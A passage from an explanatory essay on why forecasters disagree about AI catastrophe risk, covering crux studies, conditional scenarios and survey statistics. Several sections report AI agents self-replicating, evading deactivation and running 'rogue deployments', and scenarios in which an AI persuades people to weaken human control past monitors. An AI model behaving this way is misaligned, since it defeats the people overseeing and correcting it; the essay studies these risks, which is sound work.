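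The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31 hours. The sceptics did extra reading on the case for worrying about AI. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main dispute. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum turned combative.

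Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events before 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took people about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These are P(s) and P(H | s) in the probability rule for Ruth and Joel. FRI then calculated the risk that each person's estimates implied if the event did not happen.

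### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Almost all of that change came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

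Argument does not seem to explain most of the fall in forecasts. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response as their reason. One of the others had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. Like Hemming and colleagues, Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

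Two of the six explanations do reveal unstated context. One participant lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and wrote, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". That person had assumed that governments would do little, without saying so and perhaps without noticing. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which the definition doesn't cover, so this participant may have been counting the wrong thing at first. A fuller question might have prompted both corrections on the first day, but the one with a published figure changed the estimate by only three percentage points.

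### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Both groups mostly agreed that the sceptical case was that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people can respond to danger as it appears. They also mostly agreed that the case for worry was that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue what people intend, that companies have incentives to be careless, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented.

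Some of the gaps in these summaries involve background assumptions. The sceptics argued that 2100 is too early for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. This argument is missing from the main points that Rosenberg and colleagues drew from the concerned group's summaries, though a few of the group's members mentioned delays in putting AI to use. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that this claim is missing from the sceptics' version. A person could therefore repeat all the other side's explicit arguments without knowing what that side assumed about timing or about what happens if nobody does anything special.

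The evidence on mutual understanding is also fairly weak. The researchers themselves judged whether the summaries matched, and they didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some complained of being misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding theory "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because there is good evidence that most participants knew the other side's main arguments, but much weaker evidence that they knew what future the other side had in mind.

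### What would change somebody's mind

FRI used two measures to rank the cruxes. The first, value of information, estimates how much a person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Call the main question U, for existential catastrophe by 2100, and the crux C. Then

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

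KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Forecasters can score a prediction by taking the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL(p, q) is the average improvement in that score from using p instead of q, if p is right. A crux therefore has high value when either answer is reasonably likely and learning the answer would change the forecast a lot.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will demonstrate by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her risk estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. The formula gives this question a value of 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question is about 2% as valuable to her as certainty. Although small, that value would have put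 the question near the top of the concerned group's list.

Sceptics have to expect much smaller changes in their forecasts, because a person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A person at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. So FRI also reported each value as a percentage of the most that person could learn. On that scale, the best crux for the median participant was worth 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

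Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would average 4% growth to 2030 and whether the United States would require testing of AI systems before release. Sometimes the wording was the problem. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but a question about published demonstrations of it had no value. Wesley, a concerned participant (all names are aliases), objected that the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted as a demonstration.

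These rankings show what people would learn from events. To find unstated context, it is more useful to compare the two groups' forecasts when both suppose the same event has happened.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned | Chance of it: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
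| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

The two groups' median forecasts come within two points of each other if alignment is assumed to be solved. Their disagreement was still substantive, because both groups expected alignment to remain unsolved but disagreed about whether a solution mattered. The sceptics gave a solution only a 5% chance, and finding one would not have changed their median forecast, since they expected humanity to survive without it. The gap therefore did not come from different unstated assumptions about whether alignment would be solved.

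For each group, the most informative crux before 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that important evidence had turned up, which would explain the result without anyone copying their friends.

### Blake and Yael

The second measure, value of discrimination, estimates how much closer two people's views would be if both learned the answer to a crux. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question that did best was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A version of this question was the best crux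 for 49 of the pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, who were the median pair on this question. Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. To weight the two outcomes, FRI converted each figure to odds, multiplied the odds and took the square root. Blake's odds of 0.176 and Yael's of 0.460 give combined odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%.

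| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in points | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |
| Expected, with a 22.2% chance of yes | | | 21.7 | 1.074 |

Simple weighting gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48. The difference comes from how FRI measured disagreement. A footnote explains that it used KL divergence instead of subtracting one percentage from the other. It added what Blake would gain by switching to Yael's view if Yael is right to what Yael would gain by switching to Blake's if Blake is right. For two probabilities p and q, the sum simplifies to

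D = (p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

The last column of the table shows the results. The expected fall from 1.135 to 1.074 is 5.3%, which matches the published 5.35% apart from rounding. The figure of 21.48 seems to be the original 22.7 points reduced by 5.35%, rather than an expected gap in points. Measured in points, the question closes 1.0 of the 22.7, or 4.6%. By either measure, about 95% of the disagreement remains.

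A "yes" would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move. The gap would narrow only after a "no", which would reassure Yael. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% after a "yes" and 19.4% after a "no", weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes". The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points if we use Yael's probabilities, and shrinks only if we use the combined 22.2% chance of a "yes" instead. The 5% mainly reflects a disagreement about what AI will be able to do by 2030, which events should settle.

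Resolving some cruxes would probably widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant, puts the risk at 30%, and would drop to 15% if alignment researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire puts it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so they should expect to end up slightly further apart.

A low score on this measure doesn't prove that 95% of the disagreement is substantive. FRI asked about one crux at a time, and several surprises together might move people much further. The measure also depends on how likely people think an event is, so an unlikely event can score low even if two people would agree completely if it happened.

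### Where the METR question stands

The question stays open until 31 December 2030. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in work for the UK's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on other computers and keeping it running there. The researchers found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly.

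METR came closer to answering the question in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, gives the main conclusions. The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

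On a strict reading, the answer is still "no", because the agents could not reliably evade deactivation. But the question doesn't specify how hard people must try to deactivate them. An agent might survive a routine clean-up by starting spare copies of itself, yet still be shut down by a determined security team. FRI let whichever project did the testing set the standard of effectiveness, so two people could accept all of METR's findings and still disagree about the answer.

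METR's findings make the sceptics' median forecast of a 1% chance of a "yes" look low. But a "yes" would not move them far towards the concerned group's view. In 2023, the median sceptic expected a "yes" to raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group's median would be 25%.

### The same words and different futures

The two groups gave similar odds that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the groups seem to have pictured very different things. Sceptics often expected such AI to remain a tool, to be clumsy in the physical world, or to leave many important tasks to people. They gave a median 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed,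 because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

As with Field's respondents, most of these pictures are beliefs about the future that the other side rejects. The sceptics understood that "powerful AI" meant more than a chatbot, but they thought a system could meet the definition and still be a long way from running the world.

Participants also estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous record by at least 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's. But participants did not divide by group over how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no difference. The concerned group itself split five to six.

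Their comments suggest why. Stella took such growth to mean that people had found a way to control very capable AI. Hank thought that a world sharing the same AI technology might be more exposed when something went wrong. Xander imagined a year of explosive growth that humanity had already survived, which was reassuring. These different scenarios all fit the same wording. The detailed rules also excluded output from AI outside human control, so a "yes" would imply a good deal of control. A participant who missed that clause could easily have imagined a more dangerous boom.

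Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that this happened more widely. In their example, two people suppose that an AI has resisted being shut down. One imagines an AI defying powerful governments, and the other imagines an incident that only technically meets the question's criteria. They then give different forecasts, although they might have agreed if they had both imagined the same event. James, a sceptic, explained that an AI could pass the METR test in "a very weak" form, and that nothing in the question required it to harm anyone. Several concerned participants thought a "yes" might lower the risk, since evaluators would have caught the danger in time. These readings differ in how strong the AI is and in how people respond to it.

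A question about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, gives a similar sign. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if these happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, which also clarified what would count. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Careless first answers may explain some of this, but people picturing roughly the same disasters would have to disagree extraordinarily about them to differ that much.

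No one measured how much of the gap these different pictures explain. FRI could have asked participants to describe the event they had in mind, swapped the descriptions between the two sides, and asked for new forecasts. The conditional forecasts probably reflect some unstated context as well as real disagreement.

### A thousand years of bad outcomes

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer time. The resulting survey covered extinction from AI (whether through misuse, an AI's intention or an accident), AI halving the human population, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10. The median estimate of the chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

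Loosening the definition and extending the deadline have different effects, and so does the choice between comparing forecasts by subtraction and by division.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecasts | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
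| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The 60% question tests whether the two sides disagreed only because the original definition was so strict. Sceptics often argued that some people would survive in remote places, which would rule out extinction but leave the event almost as terrible. If that had been the main source of disagreement, the groups' forecasts should have been closer on the 60% question. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as closer, which is true of their ratio, but the gap over whether AI will kill most of humanity was 31 percentage points, larger than on the original question. This suggests the two sides were not mainly disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

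The wider set of outcomes brings the ratio down to 4.6. So some sceptics who seemed to dismiss AI risk were dismissing one extreme version of it. The sceptics' median forecast for a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100 was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. Many sceptics found their own forecasts alarming. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

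Only the longer deadline brings the forecasts close together in points, and here the apparent agreement starts to come apart.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median. Taken at face value, the two groups' figures imply that the sceptics would be the more worried group if the world reached 2100 without any of these disasters. They would see roughly a 35% chance of one in the following centuries, compared with about 6% for the concerned group.

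The two groups also expect different kinds of harm. The concerned group's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 12% for extinction caused intentionally by an AI, 3% for accidents and 0.5% for human misuse. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Extinction probably accounts for a good part of the concerned group's 35% and almost none of the sceptics' 7.6%.

Drawing on the survey, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours correctly noted in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. But the 40% and 30% are different forecasts with similar totals. They show agreement that AI could eventually do great harm, but not about when, how or how badly.

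A more generous interpretation is that both groups think AI becoming more powerful than humanity would be about equally dangerous, and differ only on when it will happen. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". If the groups differed only on timing, they would resemble the version of Ruth and Joel who agree about what rapid progress would bring but disagree about how likely it is.

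That would still be a real disagreement, with a gap of 405 years. The study also has some evidence against the idea. When participants supposed that explosive economic growth would come by 2070, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5% and the median concerned participant put it at 26%. This doesn't refute the idea, because explosive growth isn't the same as AI taking over from humanity. A direct test would be to ask the sceptics to suppose that AI displaces humans in 2045, then say how dangerous that would be and whether they would mind, since some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad.

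### What 22 people can show

FRI chose participants because they disagreed, and left out everyone in the middle. So the study can show what keeps two distant groups apart, but not how much AI researchers or the public disagree on average, or how much of that disagreement comes from unstated context. The median of eleven people can also depend on one or two of them. Few of the cruxes were clearly better than the others once the researchers allowed for chance.

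Participants also changed their overall risk estimates during the study, so one person can have different starting points on different cruxes, according to the notes to the data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*. Yael started from 22.9% on the METR question and from 17.5% on a question about robots. That 5.4-point difference is about five times the one point by which the METR question should narrow the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates.

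People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to events. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered those forecasts substantially when politicians began paying attention. If they misjudged their reaction to that, they may also misjudge how other events would change their forecasts.

The sceptics were also unusual in that all of them had already spent part of 2022 arguing about AI extinction in the tournament, which defined it precisely, and they had practice at reading questions closely. They had probably cleared up the easiest misunderstandings before this project began. Two strangers swapping P(doom) figures on social media have had no such chance, so stating their assumptions might close much more of the gap between them than it did here.

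## Do forecasters agree once the AI scenario is fixed?

Each crux in the FRI project fixed one event and left the rest of the future open. A more direct way to remove unstated context is to give all forecasters the same written account of what AI can do by a certain date, then ask them what will follow.

The most thorough study of this kind is about the American economy, not catastrophe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality in 2030 and 2050, both on their own view of the future and on the supposition that AI progress by 2030 matched one of three scenarios:

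- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person five days, its automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
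- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outdoes every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

In the scenarios, an ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

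### Growth with and without a scenario

Here are the economists' forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scenario supposed | | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.0% |
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% to 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% to 4.5% |

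Economists' forecasts are slightly closer together when they assume slow or moderate AI progress, but further apart when they assume rapid progress. The middle half of their forecasts spans 1.0 percentage point with no scenario, 0.7 points under slow progress, 0.8 under moderate progress and 1.6 under rapid progress. By the measure used for Ruth and Joel, the slow scenario closes 30% of the gap and the moderate scenario closes 20%, while the rapid scenario widens it by 60%.

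Disagreement grows even more within the other groups of specialists. When AI experts assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts widens from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points, and for superforecasters it widens from 0.6 to 2.0. The groups also disagree more with each other. With no scenario, the median economist expects 2.5% growth in the late 2040s and the median AI expert expects 3.0%. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects 3.5% and the median AI expert expects 5.3%.

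Much of the original agreement therefore came from a shared belief that rapid progress is unlikely, as in the case where Ruth and Joel disagreed more once they both assumed rapid progress.

FRI repeated a shorter version of the main study in February 2026 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy research. The middle half of 231 experts' growth forecasts spanned 0.9 percentage points when no scenario was given and 3.0 points when they assumed rapid AI progress. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress more likely than the main study's economists did, giving it a median probability of 20% rather than 10%. Yet the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5% in both samples. The samples differ in other ways, but the matching forecasts are what one would expect if economists' views about the pace of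 AI had little effect on their growth forecasts.

### Where the economists' disagreement comes from

Karger and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the disagreement concerns the pace of AI and how much concerns its effects. Respondents had given a median growth forecast, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's three numbers and pooled the curves. They split the variance of the result, a standard measure of spread, into four parts:

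V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Y is growth, R indicates whether progress is rapid, and I is a forecaster picked at random. E stands for an average and V for a variance.

The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. The table compares this pair with the real economists, following the order of the formula.

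| Part of the variance | What it measures | A and B | Economists: growth to 2030 | Economists: labour force in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty within a scenario | How unsure each person is about the outcome, even knowing the scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | How far people's expected outcomes differ when they suppose the same scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
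| Uncertainty about the scenario | How unsure each person is about which scenario will happen, so far as it affects the outcome | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | How far people's different odds for the scenarios would separate their forecasts | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement between economists about which AI scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in their growth forecasts. Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario accounts for another 4.9%. Together, these make up the 5.1% of variance that comes from differences between scenarios (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). The formula isolates the disagreement by using the group's average forecast for each scenario and letting only the economists' odds differ.

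The 78.7% is also uncertainty rather than disagreement, because an economist who was certain that AI would progress rapidly would still be unsure about wars, recessions and how quickly companies would change. With both kinds of uncertainty left out, 98% of the economists' disagreement about growth is about what happens within a scenario, and 2% is about which scenario to expect. For A and B, about 78% of the disagreement is about which scenario to expect, so the method can detect a dispute about the pace of AI.

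Economists disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them put the chance of slow progress below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. The 0.3% is small because they don't think the pace matters much for growth by 2030. Their forecasts imply that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so if one economist gave it a 20% chance and another gave it 6.7%, their growth forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. The same difference in odds would matter a lot if they thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth.

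The calculation also understates disagreement about the pace of AI, because it combines slow and moderate progress. (Karger and colleagues asked for high and low figures only for the rapid scenario and with no scenario specified.) If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the difference between their growth forecasts counts as disagreement within the combined scenario. The effect is probably small. If everyone held the median forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, different odds for these scenarios would account for only one or two points of the 16.1%. Disagreement about the pace of AI would then be roughly a tenth of all disagreement instead of a fiftieth.

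Forecasters disagree more over longer periods, even under the same AI scenario. In forecasts of the share of American adults who will be in the labour force in 2050, this disagreement accounts for 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts. For the AI experts, it accounts for more of the variance than their own uncertainty does. The median economist expects the share to fall from about 62% now to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid.

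### Is the argument about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion from published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote his view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and less over how quickly businesses will adopt it or how easily its services will replace those of people.

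Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points to 30. By 2035, a difference of that size would amount to nearly a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The highest and lowest forecasts assume different AI capabilities. Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 points assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years, because it could help with 20% of tasks and automating 23% of those would be profitable. Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth assumes that machines can do everything within 20 years. The 30% comes from a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, though Erdil says he doesn't expect that much growth in the United States over the next ten years.

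Each of these numbers is closer to a conditional forecast than to a rival prediction. We can't tell from them what Acemoglu would predict if machines could do everything. Karger and colleagues agree that his forecasts and those of the more optimistic theorists could be partly reconciled, since both rely on similar economic mechanisms but apply them to very different kinds of AI.

One disagreement in Cunningham's table fits his explanation less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula as Acemoglu, also for the next decade, but read the evidence for its inputs differently. Some of those inputs concern what AI can do, and others how much of it businesses would find worth using. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate was 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's.

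Cunningham and Karger et al. may each be right about the people they studied. Cunningham compared forecasts that differ more than 400-fold, including some that assume full automation. The economists in Karger et al.'s survey mostly expected growth of 2% to 3%, so radical views about AI could explain little of the disagreement among them. Karger et al. contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 were in the final sample. They acknowledge that the sample and the scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations. They also displayed historical growth figures prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those figures, and capped growth at 10% when pooling the curves, although some AI experts had forecast much higher growth.

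### From growth to catastrophe

Someone can expect modest growth from advanced AI and still think it dangerous, so these percentages can't be applied to catastrophe. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP between 19 May and 10 June 2026 whether AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on the scenario.

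| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even if two experts agree on how dangerous rapid and slow AI progress would each be, the one who pictures rapid progress could give a risk estimate five times as high as the one who pictures slow progress, and twelve times as high for 2030.

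The effect is modest in percentage points, however. In LEAP's February survey, the middle half of experts put the chance of rapid progress between 10% and 30%. If two experts at those limits shared the median forecasts in the table and treated everything short of rapid progress as slow, their overall estimates for 2100 would be 2.8% and 4.4%. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates would differ by only eight points. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration were 31 points apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people by 2100, a much worse disaster. Different expectations about the pace of progress to 2030 can't explain a gap that large if both sides would give forecasts like these for the same scenario.

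But the table doesn't show whether LEAP's experts agree, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports medians without the spread. The median under rapid progress would be 10% whether every expert said 10% or a third each said 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Across LEAP's earlier forecasts, disagreement between people made up about half of the total variance, and the panel's growth forecasts varied a good deal under rapid progress. Its forecasts of catastrophe are probably not much more uniform.

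The experts' written reasons suggest that they differed on at least one assumption. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some thought smaller disasters would force governments to act before AI killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how people respond, so each reader has to assume a response, as Ruth and Joel did with the original claim.

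They also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI. Those who gave it a larger share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a smaller share saw the other dangers as largely separate. The question's wording, "directly caused by AI", leaves it unclear whether to count a pandemic that spreads because an AI system failed to detect it.

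LEAP's experts and superforecasters were much closer to each other on narrower questions than the groups in earlier studies were on extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a median 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So the two groups seem to roughly agree on whether governments will start to intervene, though they may disagree on whether intervention would prevent a catastrophe.

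### Eight experts read the same five scenarios

A much smaller study shows what people can add to even a detailed scenario. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) wrote five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone to make a decision that weakens human control over AI. Eight researchers with experience in loss of control or related fields, such as cybersecurity, rated how realistic each scenario was, estimated how much the AI's persuasion would matter, and ranked the five by risk.

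The rankings had little in common. Four of the five scenarios each received every rank from most to least risky, and the fifth received every rank except the highest. One person had read the ranking scale backwards, so their ranking was the reverse of their views until Levy and colleagues checked with them and corrected it.

The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they pictured different safeguards. People who found a scenario unrealistic tended to focus on what would stop it, such as software that monitors the AI's messages. People who found it realistic seemed to assume the AI had already got past those obstacles, and asked whether the person would then be persuaded. In one case, a participant thought persuasion would raise the chance of the bad decision by less than five percentage points because automated monitors would catch the problem anyway. Several others estimated an increase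 of more than 30 points, and one of them expected people to trust an assistant that had usually been reliable.

These are answers to different questions. A person could believe both that the safeguards usually work and that persuasion is very effective when the safeguards fail. Levy and colleagues recommend spelling out the safeguards and asking for estimates under different assumptions about them. They also recommend letting participants discuss what they had assumed, as Hemming and colleagues did with the Great Barrier Reef questions.

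Some disagreement looked substantive. For example, participants differed over whether a person's emotional bond with an AI would make it much more persuasive. The study had eight participants and no second round of answers, so it can't show how much closer the rankings would be if the scenarios were described better. Ranks are also relative, so two people with opposite rankings might still think all five scenarios are about equally dangerous.

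### Agreement about strong AGI

Two well-known camps have tried something similar without a survey. *AI 2027*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025, the five published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

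Both camps use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They define the term because different uses of it had caused a good deal of confusion. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result won't be normal if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

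On this evidence, they disagree mostly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon, which fits Cunningham's picture well. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it any time soon, and thought people would still do many jobs better than any AI for at least 50 years.

The agreement is less informative than it seems. Part of it follows from the definition, since an AI that matches the best humans at adapting to new work can also take over whatever new jobs people move into. "Not normal" also covers everything from great prosperity to extinction, and neither camp gave a probability of catastrophe.

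Kapoor and Narayanan also question the supposition itself. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could arrive. Supposing that it arrives within ten years therefore means supposing that their view is wrong. If it came gradually, they think the idea of AI as a normal technology might still be useful, though they consider the end of that gradual development too distant to plan for.

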